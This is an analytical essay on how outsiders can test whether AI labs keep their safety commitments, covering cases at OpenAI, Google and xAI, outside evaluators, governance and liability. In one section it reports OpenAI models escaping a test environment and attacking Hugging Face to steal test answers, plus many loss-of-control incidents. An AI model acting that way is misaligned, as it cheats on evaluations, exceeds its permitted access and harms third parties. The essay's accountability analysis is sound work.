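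A rise of more than 50 points looks like a material increase, although extra thinking time can raise a score without changing the underlying model. The obvious question was whether Google had tested the new version for dangerous abilities. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new risk evaluations.

Gallagher reports two answers from a Google spokesperson. The first was that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. Google had published those evaluations in November 2025 in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025). When the Midas Project followed up, the spokesperson said that Google had run further tests and that these had shown the upgrade to be safe.

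A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the Deep Think upgrade as the "technical foundation" of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This supports her inference but doesn't prove it, because two products can share improvements without being the same model.

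Google may also have kept its promise. It had committed to running new evaluations, and it says it did. But its first answer was misleading, because it implied that the old tests were sufficient and left out the new ones. A better question would have been, "Exactly which model does this product run on, and when did you finish testing that model?" Google could not have answered it by pointing to an older report unless the product ran on the older model.

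Google DeepMind lists version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, as the one in force during the Deep Think upgrade, so that is the version to check this case against. The company replaced it with version 3.1 in April 2026, two months after the upgrade.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity, meaning it might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

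OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists risks in one column and the safeguards OpenAI must have in another. For models with High ability in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) "for large-scale internal deployment", which means wide use by OpenAI's own staff. That column lists no other condition.

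According to the risks column, such a model could get around the controls that OpenAI uses to contain it if it also had long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI did not have the full safeguards in place. It admitted in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which could not prevent harm as the framework's standard would require. In a note, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence this one did.

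The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The risk column mentions autonomy, and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy. But the column on OpenAI's duties, where an ordinary reader would expect any exception to appear, doesn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

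OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust tests and relied on substitutes, yet it took the lack of evidence as enough reason to go without the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

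According to the system card, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". This is a further reason for caution because it shows that the model could keep working productively for a long time, though not that it could plan and carry out an attack alone.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by departing from its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*), and said that its substitute tests and internal experts had both found no long-range autonomy. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

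OpenAI published this rule in April 2025, so outsiders had almost ten months to ask about it before it mattered. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text underspecified at the time, particularly on misalignment. A simple question would have been, "If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, will you always have the misalignment safeguards in place before your staff use it widely?"

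If OpenAI had replied "always", it would have struggled to adopt the narrower reading in February. If it had replied "only if the model is also autonomous", critics could have asked how it would measure autonomy. The question might also have helped OpenAI, because if the wording was an honest mistake, the company could have corrected it before anyone had reason to suspect it of changing the rule to suit a launch.

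### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

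Fortune asked OpenAI whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. At that level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified what standards its safeguards and security must meet. OpenAI didn't answer, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

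OpenAI had some room for doubt about whether the definition of Critical had been met. One way to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. If OpenAI was still investigating, it could reasonably have said that it didn't know yet, which would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

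Less than six weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and says OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Outsiders can therefore ask OpenAI on what date it specified its Critical standards and whether it stopped developing Astra until then. The overview doesn't show that the models in the July attack had reached the Critical level.

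**The missing risk tiers.** The Midas Project made a separate allegation about Astra on 14 September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Under it, the company assesses each new model and assigns it one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The tier determines which safeguards the company must use.

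*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The Midas Project counts this as at least three violations.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" and said the newer document describes how its practices align with legal requirements. OpenAI didn't explain the missing tiers in this reply. It may have assigned them privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks.

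A layperson could have found this problem in June, more than two months before Astra came out, by searching the GPT-5.6 preview's system card for the word "tier". They could also have asked OpenAI a simple question, "Which tier is this model in for loss of control?" The answer would have been a number from one to three.

If a court counted every missing tier as a separate violation, the maximum fine under SB 53 for three releases missing four tiers each would be $12 million.

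No court has ruled on either of the Midas Project's complaints. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has concentrated on the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

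California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The statutes on the complaint's first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the case may never settle whether OpenAI broke that law. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026).

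Anyone could have asked OpenAI how many times it had lost control of a model during testing. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that this had happened more than 80 times. He says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents, even though he is a state official with subpoena power.

OpenAI originally opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Three weeks after that report, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the version already in force.

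### Which failures a question could expose early

Questions are most useful for exposing narrow readings of a commitment, because a company can reveal how it interprets a rule long before it has to apply it. OpenAI could have explained its cybersecurity rule in 2025, and xAI could have said that its limit didn't cover coding models. Outsiders don't need to predict the loophole, because they can ask the company, "When would this rule not apply?" A company that answers "never" will find it harder to claim an exception later.

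A company could still answer vaguely, or say "never" and break its word. But the question would at least have made the later excuse less believable and helped outsiders tell an honest drafting mistake from an interpretation the company adopted when it needed one.

When a company simply doesn't do what it promised, outsiders can easily tell after the deadline, usually without asking the company. The failure is hard to predict, because before the deadline a company can say the work is on schedule whether or not it intends to comply. Asking for something that should already exist, such as a draft or the number of chips delivered, gives an earlier warning.

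Questions are least useful for detecting quiet changes to a commitment, because the company may not have decided on the change when it answers. OpenAI might have sincerely described its 20% promise in July 2023 and still replaced it a year later. To detect such changes, outsiders have to keep the original wording and compare it with the company's later statements.

These cases are a poor guide to how often labs break promises, because people investigate and write about broken promises more than kept ones. Suppose labs broke 20 of 100 promises, and the press covered 15 of the broken ones and five of the kept ones. Broken promises would then make up 75% of the covered cases, even though labs broke only 20% of their promises. Some failures also stay secret, so nobody can calculate the real rate from news stories. The study of the White House commitments is a better starting point because it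 checked every promise for every signatory, although it could count only what companies had made public.

The selection also affects how the companies compare. OpenAI appears most often here, but it is among the most closely watched labs, and its critics found much of their evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex in the system card OpenAI published. They would have had less evidence to use against a lab that published less.

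The suggested questions also benefit from hindsight. It is easy to think of asking about coding models after learning that xAI exempted one. A fairer test would be to write down questions about pending promises, along with the answers that would cause concern, and see how many of the later failures the questions predicted.

| Case | Kind of failure | Question to ask beforehand | Answer available at the time | Could it have exposed the problem early? |
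|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Reported non-performance, then a quiet change | How much has the team received so far? | No published figure | Yes, if OpenAI had answered |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | A hidden practice, not a broken promise | Do you use non-disparagement agreements? | None, though Stein-Perlman had asked | Yes, if OpenAI or former staff had answered |
| Access for the UK institute | Perhaps none, as the promise is in doubt | Where did you publish this commitment? | No reliable source for the promise | It could have prevented an unfair accusation |
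| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report | Late performance of a promise without a deadline | If anyone can use a model, do you count it as released? | The promises left this open | Yes, before the launch |
| xAI's framework | Plain non-performance | Will the finished version be ready by February? | A draft full of placeholders, at the deadline | Only slightly before the deadline |
| xAI's 50% limit | Narrow reading | Which models does this limit not cover? | The published limit of 50% | Yes, up to a week before the release |
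| Google's Deep Think upgrade | Possible narrow reading | Which model does this run on, and when did you test it? | Google said the tests of Gemini 3 Pro applied | Perhaps, at launch |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrow reading | Will the safeguards always be in place for a High model? | A rule with no stated exception | Yes, almost ten months before the release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Alleged non-performance | Which tier is the model in for loss of control? | No tier in the system cards since June | Yes, more than two months before the release |

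## Answers that are expensive to fake

Most of the questions that could have exposed those failures asked how a company read its own rules or how its work was going. A company can answer such questions falsely and lose nothing until someone catches it. A few other questions are harder to answer falsely. To say yes to one of these, an insincere lab must either give up something it wants to keep or rely on people it doesn't control not to contradict it, so a yes is closer to a costly signal than to cheap talk.

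### May outside evaluators publish without a veto?

A lab that says yes to this question lets outside evaluators describe its faults in public. This is a risk even for a sincere lab, since a report may embarrass it or help a rival, but the risk is much larger for a lab that has exaggerated its precautions, because the evaluators may find out. A lab also can't easily lie about the terms, because the evaluators know what they signed and often publish a summary.

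Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered evaluators better terms since they answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives as examples customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it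 doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Other terms vary by assessor. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control.

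| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected tests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the lab can redact | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
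| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions |

Two of OpenAI's restrictions go beyond redaction. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although it will test at least one. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. If no record shows this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

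Transluce's terms also require that its complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't keep the full report from the people who oversee them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its obligations under the White House accord but not Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He also gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing credible assessors. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and says its role looks a lot like contract work. An outsider who hears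 that OpenAI has "four independent assessors" should therefore ask how many write mainly for the public.

A right to publish is worth less if the lab can take out the evidence. METR finished an earlier assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a notice that no further redactions were important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. A reader who can't judge METR's methods can still compare the two notices.

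A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, which she said was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A sincere lab could also worry about helping its rivals, so the refusal is weak evidence of insincerity. But it shows that a lab can truthfully say "we have no veto" while readers see little of the evidence. METR's first report under the narrower October terms will be a better test of those terms.

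An insincere lab could imitate openness by choosing friendly evaluators, giving them something harmless to evaluate, or ending the arrangement when they find a problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

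Money is less of a problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). However, Gyges's point about revocation still applies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but banks can't dismiss those examiners.

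The asker should therefore follow a yes with "Could you end their access tomorrow, and could they tell the public if you did?" For OpenAI, another good question is "What is the longest delay you can ask for?" Transluce's six weeks began in early December, so they should end around mid-January 2027. If no report has appeared by spring, a reporter can ask Transluce whether OpenAI requested a delay.

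### Can staff and former staff criticise the company?

Many people know whether a lab lets its former employees speak freely. If the lab falsely says it does, any of them can produce a contract that shows otherwise, as happened to OpenAI in 2024. A lab whose private conduct matches its public statements loses less by letting its staff talk, since they have fewer damaging things to say.

"Does anyone who left in the past three years still have a contract that limits criticism, and may they say so?" is a better question than "Do you support whistleblowers?", which is too easy to answer. The second part matters because a secret restriction is much harder to find. Anthropic's July 2024 admission covered both parts. The company said it had been removing such terms since 1 June, had never tied them to equity that staff had already earned, and would let anyone who had signed them say so, which meant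 a reporter could check with former employees.

A lab could drop its non-disparagement clauses and still deter former employees from criticizing it. It could write a confidentiality agreement so broad that nearly any specific criticism would breach it. A private company can also decide which former employees may take part in its share sales, so a critic could be left with shares she can't sell. A reporter can ask about both practices, and former staff who have tried to sell will know whether the company let them.

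A published whistleblowing policy lets outsiders see whom it protects, where people can take a concern, and whether the lab promises not to retaliate. OpenAI published its policy in 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Meta has said its full policy isn't public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai has no clear channel for whistleblowers.

A company with a good policy can still treat its critics badly. The institute found Meta's policy reasonably good, but said Meta had undermined it by "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and by suppressing dissent in other ways. In 2025, for example, Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her critical memoir. The dispute was mainly about Facebook, not AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta could reasonably take it as a warning.

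California's SB 53 has made some of the basic answers less informative. Since January 2026 it has barred AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to their managers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. A lab that says it has a channel may only be obeying the law. The law protects only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who discovers a problem by chance may not qualify. Outsiders can ask whether the lab's own policy goes further than the law requires, by covering engineers and contractors or by letting them go to the press.

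### What business has the lab turned down?

Any lab can claim to put safety before profit, but if it names a customer it refused, that customer can dispute the story. Refusing a customer who would have brought in little money is still weak evidence of how the lab would act when more was at stake.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model in early 2026 because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The contract, which the Pentagon announced in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so even the full contract would have brought in less than 1% of that each year.

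The Pentagon then made a bigger threat to Anthropic's business by designating it a supply-chain risk, which also endangered its sales to companies that work for the military. An insincere lab would have had good reason to accept the terms before the designation. But the dispute also brought Anthropic much favourable publicity, and its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. Nobody outside the company knows whether it lost or gained money overall.

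The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will defend two specific limits against a powerful customer. It is weaker evidence about the company's other military work. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Its review panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

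When reporters asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He also said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. Both statements may be true, but a lab that can't see how a customer uses its model depends on that customer to report whether its limits were respected. Anyone impressed by the refusal should ask Anthropic, "How would you find out if a customer crossed one of your lines?"

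The refusal is also weak evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model. A lab that refuses one customer can still sell to all the others, but a long delay could weaken its position with every customer at once.

A lab might instead say that it gave up revenue by pausing the training of a model. Outsiders can't see training start or stop, so they should give such a claim little weight until the lab supplies dates and someone else confirms them. An embedded evaluator could confirm the dates. In its work at OpenAI, for instance, METR will examine records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A reporter could ask METR whether its agreement would let it confirm a pause.

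### Who besides the chief executive can stop a release?

Suppose an independent committee would block ten launches over the next decade. A sincere chief executive would have stopped eight of them anyway, so the committee deprives her of two. An insincere one would have stopped only one, so the committee deprives him of nine. He has much more reason to avoid creating such a committee, or to make sure that it can't act. (The figures are invented, but the difference holds whenever the committee's judgement is closer to the sincere executive's.)

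The asker should ask who, by name, has the power to pause and who can remove that person or body. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* sets a high standard, calling for a board or similar body to hold this power instead of the executives. Its members should own no equity in the company, understand the risks and be technically competent. A layperson can check their equity more easily than their competence.

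**OpenAI.** Under the 2025 restructuring, the foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, so outside investors can't simply vote them out. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could order safety measures, up to halting a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results internally, has less power because the company's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI take away that ability. The two bodies have similar names, so a reporter told that "our safety group signs off on launches" needs to ask which one is meant.

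The committee has considerable formal power, but its independence is harder to judge. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business, though the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not.

OpenAI's history shows why formal power may not be enough. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back as chief executive within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. They had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they couldn't keep the company together afterward. The Safety and Security Committee would face similar pressure if it blocked a launch worth billions of dollars, although the attorneys general could now support it.

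Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has a veto in one important case. It must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. In other cases, it can influence launches only through the directors it elects.

Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, an arrangement Stein-Perlman asked about in 2024. It has become easier to investigate since Anthropic sold shares to the public, because public companies must file their charters with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anyone can search the charter for the rules on changing it and compare them with the list of large shareholders. For example, if changing the Trust required 75% of the votes and the founders held 30%, outside investors could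 do it only with the founders' help.

The institute says it is still unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt deployment independently of the company's executives, so even the body's name would be new information.

An insincere lab could imitate any of these arrangements by appointing agreeable people. The best check is whether the body has ever stopped or delayed a release the chief executive wanted. A lab that can't give an example may have had no such conflict, particularly if the body is new, but several years without an example would make the body's power look less real.

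Preparation for a halt is also hard to fake. The essay on endorsing an AGI lab suggests that the company should tell every new employee that it expects to pause eventually and that their equity might then collapse. A lab that wasn't serious would be reluctant to say this to people it was trying to hire. Commenters added that a lab approaching the danger point should already be moving computing power to safety research and planning what its other researchers would do during a pause. A job applicant can check by asking a few employees what the company told them about a pause when they joined.

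### Which binding law does the lab support?

A lab that endorses a law gives up some freedom to change its mind if the law passes and requires something the lab wouldn't do anyway. An insincere lab would therefore prefer to praise regulation in general. An asker should name a bill and say, "Do you support this bill as written, and which clause would force you to change something?" rather than ask whether the lab supports regulation.

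The public part of the answer is easy to check in California, where legislative committees publish lists of the organisations that support or oppose each bill. Federal lobbying reports are less helpful because they show which bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote, which is better evidence of commitment than praising a law already in force. But Anthropic had already published a safety framework and system cards, so complying required fairly little of it. Anthropic had also been more hesitant about SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

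In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. The request may reflect what the company learned from the attack on Hugging Face, but an insincere company under investigation would also have had reason to make it, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. The wording of OpenAI's proposed amendments is more useful. If one of them would have required something OpenAI hadn't been doing, the company was asking for a real constraint.

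Private drafts of legislation can reveal more than public endorsements. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators wouldn't have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

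The draft doesn't prove that Anthropic's public support for regulation is insincere. A company might offer a modest bill because it thinks a stricter one would fail, and even this version would have given the government a new power to block models. But Amodei went further in a later essay, where he suggested that Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. When the revised bill appears, anyone can check whether it gives a federal centre that power or still requires the government to persuade a court first.

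A large lab may also support a law because smaller competitors would find it harder to obey, or because a weak federal law would replace stricter state ones. The second motive is easier to detect, since a reader can search the bill for the word "preempt". The Future of Life Institute recommends that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. A reporter could send each company a safety statement by one of its executives alongside its position on a bill and ask how it reconciles the two.

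### Will the lab answer where a false statement is illegal?

A false answer is riskier when the law forbids it. SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models, or about how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

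The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would therefore be difficult to punish for saying "We believe our safeguards are strong", because the state would have to show that the belief was dishonest or unreasonable. By contrast, dated records could show whether a statement like "Outside testers finished their work before our staff used the model" is true. Asking for specific facts about the past therefore makes the law more useful and the answer easier to check.

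The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

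These FTC inquiries make false answers riskier even before any fine, because investigators, unlike reporters, can compare a lab's public statements with its internal records. For a first offence, the commission usually obtains an order instead of a penalty. A company that breaks the order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, which add up quickly if each misled customer counts as a separate violation. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

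Liability can also make honest labs say less. Suppose that, without legal risk, 80% of genuine labs and 70% of performative ones would answer yes to a question about their safeguards. A yes would raise an asker's confidence that a lab is genuine from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose the risk of prosecution lowers the rates to 50% and 10%, because lawyers advise some honest labs to keep quiet and most dishonest ones no longer dare to lie. A yes would then raise the asker's confidence to 83%. But if the asker's labs are half genuine and half performative, only 30% of them would say yes, compared with 75% before. (These figures are illustrative.)

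Silence also becomes harder to interpret during an investigation. Almost any lawyer would tell a company under subpoena to avoid new statements about the matters in dispute, whether or not it had done anything wrong. A refusal to discuss the details of the Hugging Face attack is therefore weaker evidence against OpenAI now than it was in July. But a refusal to say whether its evaluators can publish is still informative, because the investigators aren't examining the evaluators' agreements.

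An outsider without legal training can still use the law by asking a lab, "Will you put that in your published safety framework?" An honest lab may refuse if the statement is likely to go out of date, but it has less reason to refuse a dated statement about something it has already done. An insincere lab could write something literally true but misleading, so the reader should check whether the written version is narrower than the spoken one.

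### Ranking the questions

The table ranks the questions by how well they are likely to separate sincere from insincere labs and how easily a layperson can check the answers. The order is a matter of judgement.

| Rank | Question | How well it separates labs | How easily a layperson can check it | Easiest way to imitate a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May outside evaluators publish without a veto? | Well | Easily, from the evaluators | Redact most of the evidence |
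| 2 | Can former staff criticise you, and may they reveal any restriction? | Fairly well | Easily, from former staff | Rely on broad confidentiality agreements |
| 3 | Who besides the chief executive can stop a release, and who can remove them? | Very well, if the power is real | Formal power from public documents, real power only after a conflict | Appoint agreeable people |
| 4 | Will you put that answer in your safety framework? | Fairly well for specific facts, poorly for opinions | Easily, from the document | Write something narrower |
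| 5 | What business have you turned down? | Well if the loss was large, but few labs have an example | Fairly easily, if the customer is public | Refuse work of little value |
| 6 | Which binding law do you support as written? | Poorly, unless the law would change what the lab does | Public positions easily, private lobbying only after a leak | Support a weak bill |

An insincere chief executive would probably find a real outside veto harder to accept than an embarrassing report, so the question about power would come first if outsiders could check its answer as easily as the answer about publishing. But anyone can read a published report, while a veto that exists on paper may fail when someone tries to use it.

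The order will also change as labs adapt. Once the companies that signed the White House accord have hired external auditors, a reporter will learn little by asking whether a lab has one, and more by asking each auditor what the lab removed from the last audit report.

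## Where simple questioning fails

A lab can hire an auditor, publish a policy and answer every question well, and still build its models as it did before. Sociologists call this decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, or between that practice and its intended result.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the offices and procedures outsiders expect, then keep these from interfering with the work, which creates a gap between policy and practice. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), drew attention to the gap between practice and result, where staff follow a policy faithfully but it doesn't achieve its purpose.

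Suppose a lab promises to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons. If it skips the test whenever a launch is late, an outsider might find out by asking when it last ran the test. But if it always runs the test and the test can't detect the danger, the outsider would need to understand biology to notice.

### What the chemical industry's promises achieved

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Later that decade the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes of practice that members had to adopt. The codes covered matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies, but the programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored them.

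Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

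Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than their peers, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. Someone who asked a chemical company in 1992 whether it was a member, and was reassured by a yes, would therefore have tended to trust the worse performers.

The slower improvement doesn't prove that the programme made members worse, because the firms that joined differed from the others in many ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

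The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), where they estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If AI labs behave similarly, they will keep promises to guard against model theft more reliably than promises to prevent harm that falls mostly on others.

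### When self-regulation changes conduct

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines when companies follow through on such promises. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

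Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep theirs. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

These results suggest that an outsider should give more weight to a lab's record than to the quality of its latest promise, and should treat promises it makes while under investigation with some caution. They also give a reason to expect more from the safety frameworks that California can enforce than from the voluntary White House accord.

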